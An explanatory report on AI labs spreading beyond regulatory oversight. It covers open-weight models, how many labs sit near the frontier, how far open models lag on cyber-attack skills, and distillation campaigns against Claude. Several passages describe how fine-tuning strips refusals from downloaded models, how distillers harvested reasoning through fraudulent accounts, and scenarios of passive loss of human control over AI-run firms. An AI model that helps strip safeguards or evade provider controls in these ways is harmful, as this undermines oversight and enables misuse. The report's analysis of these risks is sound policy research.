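# The spread of AI labs beyond regulatory oversight: arguments for and against

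## What does it mean for AI labs to spread beyond oversight, and why is it disputed?

The spread of AI labs beyond regulatory oversight is the growth in the number of organisations that can build, alter or run capable AI but that no public authority can inspect. An AI lab, or developer, is any organisation that trains AI models or substantially modifies them, from a company with many data centres to three people renting a server. Oversight is the power of a public body, or of an outside evaluator with real access, to examine a developer's work and require changes. Until recently, only a few companies had the money and hardware to build a leading model, so a regulator could hope to know every developer that mattered. Cheaper methods and freely downloadable models have made that less realistic, and researchers, companies and governments disagree, sometimes bitterly, about whether this is a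 bad thing.

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its developer trains it on a vast number of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Whenever the output is wrong during training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the program so that the next output will be a little better. The resulting strengths are stored as numbers called weights. For practical purposes, the weights are the model, because anyone who has them can run it and change it.

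The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says the most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it more briefly on chosen material, to suit it to particular tasks and make it refuse dangerous requests. Training compute is the total arithmetic used throughout this process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have generally needed the most compute.

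Running a finished model is called inference. A single answer costs a tiny fraction of what training cost, and copying the weights costs next to nothing. Much of the trouble and promise comes from this difference in cost, because one developer pays for training once and everyone who later obtains the weights benefits. A developer who cannot get the weights has another shortcut in distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

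The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. (An open-source model comes with more, such as its code and training data, though people disagree about how much more the name requires.) The difference matters for oversight because it affects how much control the developer has after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how a company that hosts its own model can monitor use, cut off an abuser, withdraw the model, or improve its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse harmful requests or that detect such requests. The developer can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded.

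### Three developments under one name

Proliferation is growth in the number of independent parties able to build, modify or run capable models. The word covers three developments, which differ greatly in how much a supervisor can see.

More organisations are training models from scratch, which is the easiest kind of spread to supervise. Edward Kembery's Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), gives three reasons. Training a powerful model has taken so much compute that few companies could afford it, so there are few developers to watch. The amount of compute also roughly indicates in advance what the model will be able to do, so lawmakers can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Finally, large data centres are hard to hide. These advantages are not permanent, because better algorithms lower the compute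 that a given ability requires, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how developers could split the work among scattered machines, perhaps including consumer graphics cards. According to the same paper, leading companies are likely to benefit from this technique too, by getting round limits on their energy supply, so the field may not become more equal even if the number of labs grows.

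A much larger group can hold and alter weights that somebody else trained. Fine-tuning a downloaded model can take very little compute, so most of the signs that make training visible disappear. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems for supervisors. Anyone who runs a model privately can switch off the filters that sit outside it, and further training can undo the refusals built into its weights. A model may also be passed between many people in several countries, which can make it hard to establish who introduced a fault. Still, whoever alters a model may post it on a public site, where an inspector can find and test it.

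Operators who run agents on models they did not build may not leave even that. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction, such as browsing the web, writing and executing code, or making purchases. Its operator does not train the model and need not modify its weights. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, technology chief of the browser maker Mozilla, imagines two developers who use the same open model to build a scam-call operation and a nurse-advice hotline. The difference lies in the software around the model, so an inspector could not tell which of the two was running even by testing the model exhaustively. An agent on a closed model, however, sends its requests through the host's servers, where the host can watch it and cut it off. The host can't do this when the operator runs a private copy.

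Agents also make blame harder to assign. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of international experts, respondents placed the highest responsibility for nearly every risk on the developers of general-purpose models; one explained that those developers decide the design. That reasoning is less useful when strangers have since altered the model, or when many systems together cause the harm. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, call the problem of harm from many systems diffusion of responsibility. Their example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from various companies reacted to one another and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards, but no one company was primarily to blame.

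Kembery's dissertation was an early attempt to treat these developments as a single change. He contrasted a "Big Compute" picture, in which danger comes from a few huge and traceable training runs, with a "Proliferation" picture of small models, hidden models, models that users augment after release, decentralised computing and open weights. A hidden model might fall below a reporting threshold, exceed it and go unreported, or sit in another country. He concluded that governments would see less, would have far more people to enforce rules against, and could not reverse a release. Watching only the newest models would not be enough either, because later techniques can make old ones more capable. Much of this was conjecture, and Kembery acknowledged that the decentralised networks of 2024 were tiny. His argument is less speculative when he describes an "access-security trade-off", the difficulty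 of getting useful tools to as many people as possible while keeping them from the few who would do harm.

### The worry

A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can't recall it as a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes, and can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. This would matter less if a few careful organisations made every release. With many independent developers, each judges for itself what is safe to publish, and the least cautious in effect decide for everybody, since a single release puts the weights within anyone's reach. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that controlling which systems are developed, and how they spread, becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly argues that prevention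 alone is not enough once weights are public, so researchers need tools to trace harmful models already in circulation.

The most obvious danger is misuse. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* says that once a high-performing model no longer needs a distant data centre, nobody can detect a user who is seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon, enforce a refusal, or verify what the model is for. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops closed models, writes in *Our position on open-weights models* that he fears biology will favour the attacker. A capable enough model might help somebody weaponise a pandemic virus quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if all went well.

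The less familiar danger can arise without anyone intending harm. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a story, not a forecast, in which companies hand management over to AI because rivals that do so are faster and cheaper. Each handover makes sense to the firm that makes it. The automated firms come to trade mostly with one another, auditors find few records that a person can follow, and by the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on those firms for their basic needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general pattern passive loss of control, in which heavy reliance on AI for important decisions undermines human control. Labs outside oversight would make this worse, because if a system goes wrong and its developer is unknown, abroad or defunct, a regulator has nobody to question or order to fix it.

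### The reply

Critics of restriction think it is dangerous to let only a few approved companies work on the most capable models, because those companies would decide which research happens and who gets access, and the public would have no say. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026) calls this a "permissioned frontier". He recalls a policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade its product's answers for users who appeared to be training competing systems. The company reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski was troubled less by the decision itself than by the company's assumption that it had the right to make it.

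Open weights also let many independent teams look for faults in a model. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the chipmaker Nvidia and other technology companies, argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that reliance on a few providers creates single points of failure. With open weights, a university or a small firm can adapt a model to its own work without depending on one supplier, and the signatories expect the resulting competition to lower prices and spread the gains.

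Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that the vast majority of countries cannot train a frontier model because they lack the chips, energy and data centres. Downloading weights and adapting them locally is one of the few ways these countries can get AI that they control. The alternative is to rent AI from foreign companies and send them the nation's data.

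Critics also question whether restriction would work. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner points out that although the best models keep getting more expensive to train, any given level of ability rapidly gets cheaper to reproduce. Regulators trying to keep a particular ability away from terrorists would therefore have to monitor more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. She compares this to a nuclear bomb needing less uranium every year, until anybody with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny. Gomes expects people without approved access to turn to informal tools and foreign providers, where inspectors see less than before. Krikorian observes that a company can revoke access only from its own customers, who never included the people Amodei most fears.

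These arguments vary in strength. Delay can still be worthwhile when a barrier is imperfect, and Toner herself values the months or years between a capability's arrival and its general availability as time to prepare defences. Kembery objects to the claim that open release "democratises" AI, because giving many people a tool is different from letting them vote on it, and voters might choose to restrict it. The companies behind the open letter concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace.

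### Where people stand

AI safety researchers and security officials tend to stress the loss of control, while open-source developers, advocates of competition and governments of smaller states tend to stress the concentration of power. Commercial interests may also affect who supports open weights. Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, so they might simply have been attacking other firms' business. But Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed later, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline.

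Many people hold parts of both views. Amodei denies ever having sought a ban on open-weight models, calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asks for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Toner accepts that a single AI-assisted attack could be catastrophic and rejects indefinite restriction anyway. Simon Hedlin, in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), grants that nobody can recall a downloaded model, and concludes that the United States should build safer ones, because abandoning the field would leave it to China. The pseudonymous danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, wants governments to stop frontier development, yet sees the urgent danger in what the leading labs are building for themselves. (The writer works for a company that serves open-weight models.)

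Some of this is a difference of values. A person who dreads an irreversible catastrophe and a person who dreads unaccountable power could agree on every fact and still part ways. In practice they disagree about the facts as well:

- How many organisations can train or alter a capable model, and how long is the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one?
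- Do existing rules reach those organisations?
- What is the marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it? If the same help is a web search away, the lack of a recall matters much less.
- Can safeguards survive deliberate tampering? Casper and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make their removal sufficiently laborious.
- Does wide access help defenders more than attackers? The open letter's signatories expect that it can; Amodei thinks the opposite at least as likely and wants testing to settle it.
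- Do more developers multiply the chances of a disaster, or the chances that somebody catches a mistake in time?
- When an altered model causes harm, can a court or regulator find anyone to hold responsible?
- Does restriction shrink dangerous activity, or move it to places where nobody is looking?
- Do the costs of compliance fall hardest on small labs, so that safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from their rivals?

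## How many labs are there, and how far behind the leaders are they?

Three companies make the most capable models that outsiders have been able to test. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, the closest Google has come to the lead since February. Meta and xAI (the maker of the Grok models) also train very large models but have not kept up, which suggests that money alone does not get a company into this group. In May, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 on the index, while OpenAI's best model scored 159.

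The next group, the followers, releases strong open-weight models some months after the leaders reach the same level. Most are Chinese, including Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (which makes GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba. Mistral, in France, is also a follower. Amazon had offered its main Nova models only as a cloud service, but it joined the followers in December 2026 by releasing the weights of a model called Ergo (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think the followers became commercially serious only in the summer of 2026. DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but in their view nobody did economically valuable work with it, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work that Anthropic sells.

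People can rate these models more highly than test results justify. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described it as matching the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested it on a narrower set of abilities, cyberattack skills, and judged it probably the best open-weight model at the time for such tasks, but less capable than Opus 4.8 and well behind the strongest closed American models.

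The names so far come to eleven. A generous list would be longer, but it would not run to hundreds.

### The neolabs

Since 2024, many senior researchers have left the big AI companies to found their own labs. Investors call these startups neolabs: companies set up by scientists to pursue a long-term technical breakthrough, often with no product in sight. Radical Ventures, a venture-capital firm, counts more than 40 of them and says they have raised $40 billion. The firm owns stakes in several, including World Labs and Periodic Labs, so it has a reason to make the trend look large. Press coverage such as Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* describes the same departures but gives no total. The $40 billion figure is plausible, because five of the best-known neolabs have together raised about $17 billion, according to figures in FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*.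 It is about a tenth of the nearly $400 billion that Radical Ventures attributes to the frontier labs.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated when six prominent neolabs would first have a frontier model. It counted a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five on a recognised index or, for a lab that releases nothing, if reporting and independent experts credibly placed it at that level. The median dates were April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence, October 2031 for Reflection AI, January 2032 for Thinking Machines, October 2036 for Ineffable Intelligence, January 2038 for Discovery Loop and June 2039 for AMI Labs. These estimates are loose. The range for Safe Superintelligence runs from November 2027 to July 2039, and for four of the six labs the late end of the range is "never".

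The forecast is based mostly on compute. Thinking Machines has the best prospects of the six, with a median forecast of 0.9 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2028, while OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards ten gigawatts. Early results also support the forecast. Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, came out in October 2026 and scored 30 on an index where a model needed 54 to place fifth.

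Newcomers may have better prospects than this suggests. Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs because he thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and David Silver founded Ineffable on the similar view that machines should learn from experience instead of human text. If either is right, FutureSearch concedes, the first signs of success may not appear on a language-model leaderboard. FutureSearch also helped write a well-known forecast of very rapid AI progress, and a forecaster who expected slower progress would give newcomers more time to catch up. Radical Ventures can cite Anthropic, which broke away from OpenAI in 2021, as a precedent.

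For a regulator, when a neolab reaches the frontier may matter less than how visible it is. Reflection publishes its weights, so anyone can examine them. Safe Superintelligence plans to release no products before it reaches its goal, so a regulator who tracked AI through releases would miss it. FutureSearch expects that outsiders would learn of a breakthrough there through leaks.

### Counting models instead of labs

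Released models are easier to count than labs, and regulators can estimate their workload from the number of models above a compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various thresholds by 2028.

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute available for AI. Past records of notable models implied that training compute grew 6.3-fold a year. A forecast based on the number of chips, their efficiency and the share of them that AI developers use implied 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced an estimate of 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to inference and experiments.

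The remaining step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes, where a model's size is the compute used to train it. From 2017 to 2023 developers divided it fairly consistently, with each tenfold size band receiving about ten times as much compute as the band below. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest therefore used about 90 per cent of all training compute. In 2023 the largest was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the models in that top band used about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP between them, enough to train two models as large as Gemini Ultra or 24 models a tenth of its size. Kumar and Manning's simulation filled each size band with randomly chosen models until the compute ran out, counted them, and repeated this a thousand times.

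| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year's end | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by year's end | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

*Median forecasts from Kumar and Manning, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.*

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold grows faster each year, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest stays at 14 to 16. Suppose the largest training run takes a share *s* of the year's training compute, and developers divide the compute as described above. The number within a factor of ten is then roughly ln(10)/*s*, or 2.3/*s*, whatever the total amount of compute. Kumar and Manning let *s* vary around a typical value of 16 per cent, which gives 14 or 15 models. The steady count therefore follows mainly from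 their assumption that developers will go on dividing compute as they did before.

The intervals in Kumar and Manning's forecast contain every count observed from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they fitted the forecast to data from those years. It does better on 2024, giving 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP against 24 in Epoch's records, although they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand. The last firm count they give, for April 2025, is about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Their median of 77 for the end of 2026 is a forecast.

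These are all models, not labs, and one company can account for many of them. OpenAI released six numbered versions of GPT-5, from 5 to 5.5, in under nine months. Kumar and Manning assume that the largest run takes between a twentieth and half of all training compute. At most twenty developers can do a run that size at the low end, and at most two at the high end. Under these assumptions, their forecast of hundreds of models implies between two and twenty developers at the very top.

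The count also leaves out some of the developers who matter most here. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, all strong open-weight models from the winter of 2025–26, each used between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A regulator who relied only on the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have missed all three. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, about six months after Grok 4 scored 147 with about 86 times as much compute, though Epoch labels its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative. Followers can use less compute partly because others have gone first.

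### How long the followers take

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones by four months on average since January. That equals eight points on its general index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its October 2025 estimate as three months. The lag depends a good deal on the test, and was about seven months on one of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using the same set of tests for every period, because each test reflects the concerns of the time when it was written.

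The lag has been studied most closely for cyberattack skills. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated company networks, including one that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and the networks had no defenders.

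The open-weight models were also far cheaper to run, so a buyer who needs only last winter's abilities can now get them for much less. A full attempt on the network, using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI used advertised prices, so actual costs may differ, and V4-Pro got less far through the network than an older, second-tier Anthropic model.

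In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag. His measure combines about fifteen tests, most of which involve building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), Epoch AI's main interest in this area. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leaders had reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

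Much of Barry's disagreement with AISI probably comes from the dates they use. AISI compares release dates, while Barry appears to count back six to seven months from October. GLM-5.3 was out by August at the latest, so measuring from its release would give a lag of more like four or five months. Evidence from Anthropic suggests a similar interval. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected defenders because of its skill at building exploits. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities, although it scores five points lower on Epoch's cyber index.

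AISI's newest comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), tested the two models on three new and better-protected networks. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, so the lag was four months to a usable model and five to one that anybody can download. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, while openly released models had become more capable.

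Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable summary of the lag in cyber skills. There is no good reason to assume the same figure for biology or long research projects, which these tests do not measure.

### What the leaders have not released

All of these measurements count from the date a closed model is released or announced, but its developer had it before then. The real lag between the leaders' models and those anyone can download is therefore longer than the published lag, by an amount outsiders can rarely check.

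METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got a partial view of Anthropic's progress in the autumn of 2026. It spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

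A steady lag in months can mean a widening gap in capability. If the leaders now improve twice as fast as before, a follower six months behind trails by as much capability as one twelve months behind used to. But a follower can only keep its lag steady behind an accelerating leader by accelerating too, and AISI's results suggest that followers have done so on cyber tasks.

The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when the calculation included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or other developers may tune theirs more closely to the tests. If the second explanation also applies to the followers, the published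 lags understate how far behind they are.

METR also had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible commercial precaution, and perhaps a sensible safety one, but it prevents the public from judging the gap. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. So even at the best-known labs, an overseer who sees only released models has old information. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most of what the public knows about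 such matters comes from the companies themselves.

### Builders, modifiers and users

Three companies lead, perhaps a dozen more are within a year of them, and some forty neolabs have money and ambition, but most of those have no competitive model. People who worry about the spread of AI sometimes speak of hundreds or thousands of labs, which is too high a count for those building models near the frontier. A regulator could list all the labs counted here on two pages, though many of them would be in other countries.

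An estimate of hundreds of labs is reasonable if "lab" means anyone who trains a sizeable model from scratch. By the end of 2023, Epoch had recorded four models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 54 above 10²³, and Kumar and Manning note that the records are less complete for smaller models. They also forecast hundreds of models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028, which may be one source of the confusion.

"Thousands" is a plausible figure for the groups that modify existing models, but nobody has a proper count, and one would be hard to get because fine-tuning leaves so few outward signs. These groups can use ordinary equipment. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. Users are even more numerous. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026.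 Cloutier and colleagues put that at twice the volume going through OpenAI's API at the end of March.

Very few of the developers who modify existing models could have built those models themselves, so thousands of altered versions depend on the release decisions of about half a dozen follower labs. This dependence doesn't show up in a count of developers.

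## How do capabilities reach developers who could not have created them?

Most developers who could not train a capable model get one by downloading it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the best open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

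A developer can run a downloaded model with far less hardware than it took to train. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train, yet run on a few. By a common rule of thumb, a model with *N* parameters, or individual weights, needs about 6*N* operations per token in training and 2*N* per token when it runs. Training also covers trillions of tokens, while an answer involves only the tokens that the model reads and writes. Training a model on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about as much computation as using it to write thirty billion answers of a thousand tokens each.

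Training takes many chips at once because a few would take too long. An Nvidia H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while 30,000 of them would need a little over three months. Running the finished model mainly requires enough memory to hold the weights. A terabyte of weights needs at least thirteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or fewer of the newer chips that hold more. A small team can manage with that many, though a service with millions of customers needs far more.

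### Who is using the downloaded models?

After a seven-month inquiry, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint report of November 2026, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Someone who downloads weights need not sign a contract with the developer or pay it anything, so there may be no invoice or customer list. The committees add that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

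The committees looked closely at three companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The food-delivery company DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning at least $5,000 of computing costs. It told the committees that it could replace most of them almost immediately, though one that was part of a larger system might take six months. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees do not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

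The committees also report that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over the previous year from the leading public site for open models. This is good evidence that the models are popular, but a poor measure of how much they are used, since one engineer may download a model ten times and discard it, while another downloads it once and serves a million customers. The inquiry's evidence supports both parts of its finding, but because the three companies are examples rather than a sample, it doesn't establish what share of American businesses depend on these models.

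### Distillation

A developer who cannot download a closed model can still learn from its answers. The developer sends the model many questions, keeps the best answers, and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful, because the imitating model can then learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that this technique, called distillation, is legitimate and common, and that labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model through disguised accounts and against the competitor's terms of service.

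In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI complained to the US House about DeepSeek the same month, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). By September Anthropic was describing five campaigns and nearly 200 million exchanges, and it attributed 151 million of those exchanges to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

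A joint cybersecurity advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026 names the four developers above as well as Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", middlemen who pass requests to American models and hide where the requests come from. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The House committees drew on the advisory in finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees also cite a press estimate that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese labs, which can buy it without deception.

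DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly replied to Anthropic's first accusations of distilling Claude when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* covered them. In July, after the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, Moonshot employee Randy Xia responded directly. He pointed out that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. China's Commerce Ministry said the Americans had no evidence and were applying a double standard, since many American companies distil Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the ministry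 denied the practice and called it widespread in the same statement.

Xia's timeline is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot copied K3 wholesale from Fable. It is a weaker argument against the agencies' allegations that Moonshot used Fable's answers in a last round of fine-tuning, which can be short, and that it had been learning from older Claude models for months.

### How much did distillation contribute?

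The evidence that large-scale harvesting took place is fairly strong. Anthropic can see its own traffic, and three agencies have endorsed a detailed account. But outsiders cannot inspect most of the underlying records, and the account has flaws. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 appeared in January 2025 and both American models came out after the middle of that year, so the agencies must have meant later versions or made a mistake. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download.

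It is much less clear whether distillation explains the followers' success. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence, and some cited K3's technical innovations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). That would be persuasive evidence, but nobody outside government can check it. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation matters to China's AI sector as a whole.

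Tests of K3 give some indirect evidence about distillation. AISI and CAISI measured its ability to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It averaged 32.2 per cent, against 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, although it did well on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would acquire its coding ability but not its skill at exploits. K3 could also have scored this way because its developer spent less effort on exploits. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released the same summer, roughly matched Mythos Preview at building them, so Z.ai either trained its model in this skill itself or distilled it from a model with weaker filters.

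The agencies refer to billions of tokens, which is too few to train a large model from scratch. The harvested answers must therefore mostly have been used to fine-tune models that already had broad training. Distillation can help a lab that has trained or downloaded a strong base model, but it cannot replace the base model.

Better evidence of how much the followers depend on distillation may emerge in 2027. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes some of them: Anthropic now stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out reasoning, and limits or bans accounts that appear to be extracting answers in bulk. If other American companies adopt similar measures and distillation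 is the core of the followers' strategy, their lag should grow during 2027. If the lag stays the same despite those measures, the agencies will have overstated the importance of distillation.

### Theft, published methods and people who move

Anyone who steals a closed model's weights gets the entire model at once, without having to query it millions of times. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers, though that model was well short of the frontier. Magnier (2026) reports in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in June 2026 warned of Chinese espionage against AI. However, the accusations that American officials have set out in most detail concern harvested answers and smuggled chips. There is little evidence that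 anyone has obtained frontier weights through theft, but it is still a serious possibility because a single success could matter more than years of distillation.

Published research has spread far more capability. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper. Five years later, DeepMind published its finding that labs were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older design to the transformer, and most of the rest to DeepMind's correction. The Google and DeepMind papers were both public, so newcomers got the largest known improvements for free.

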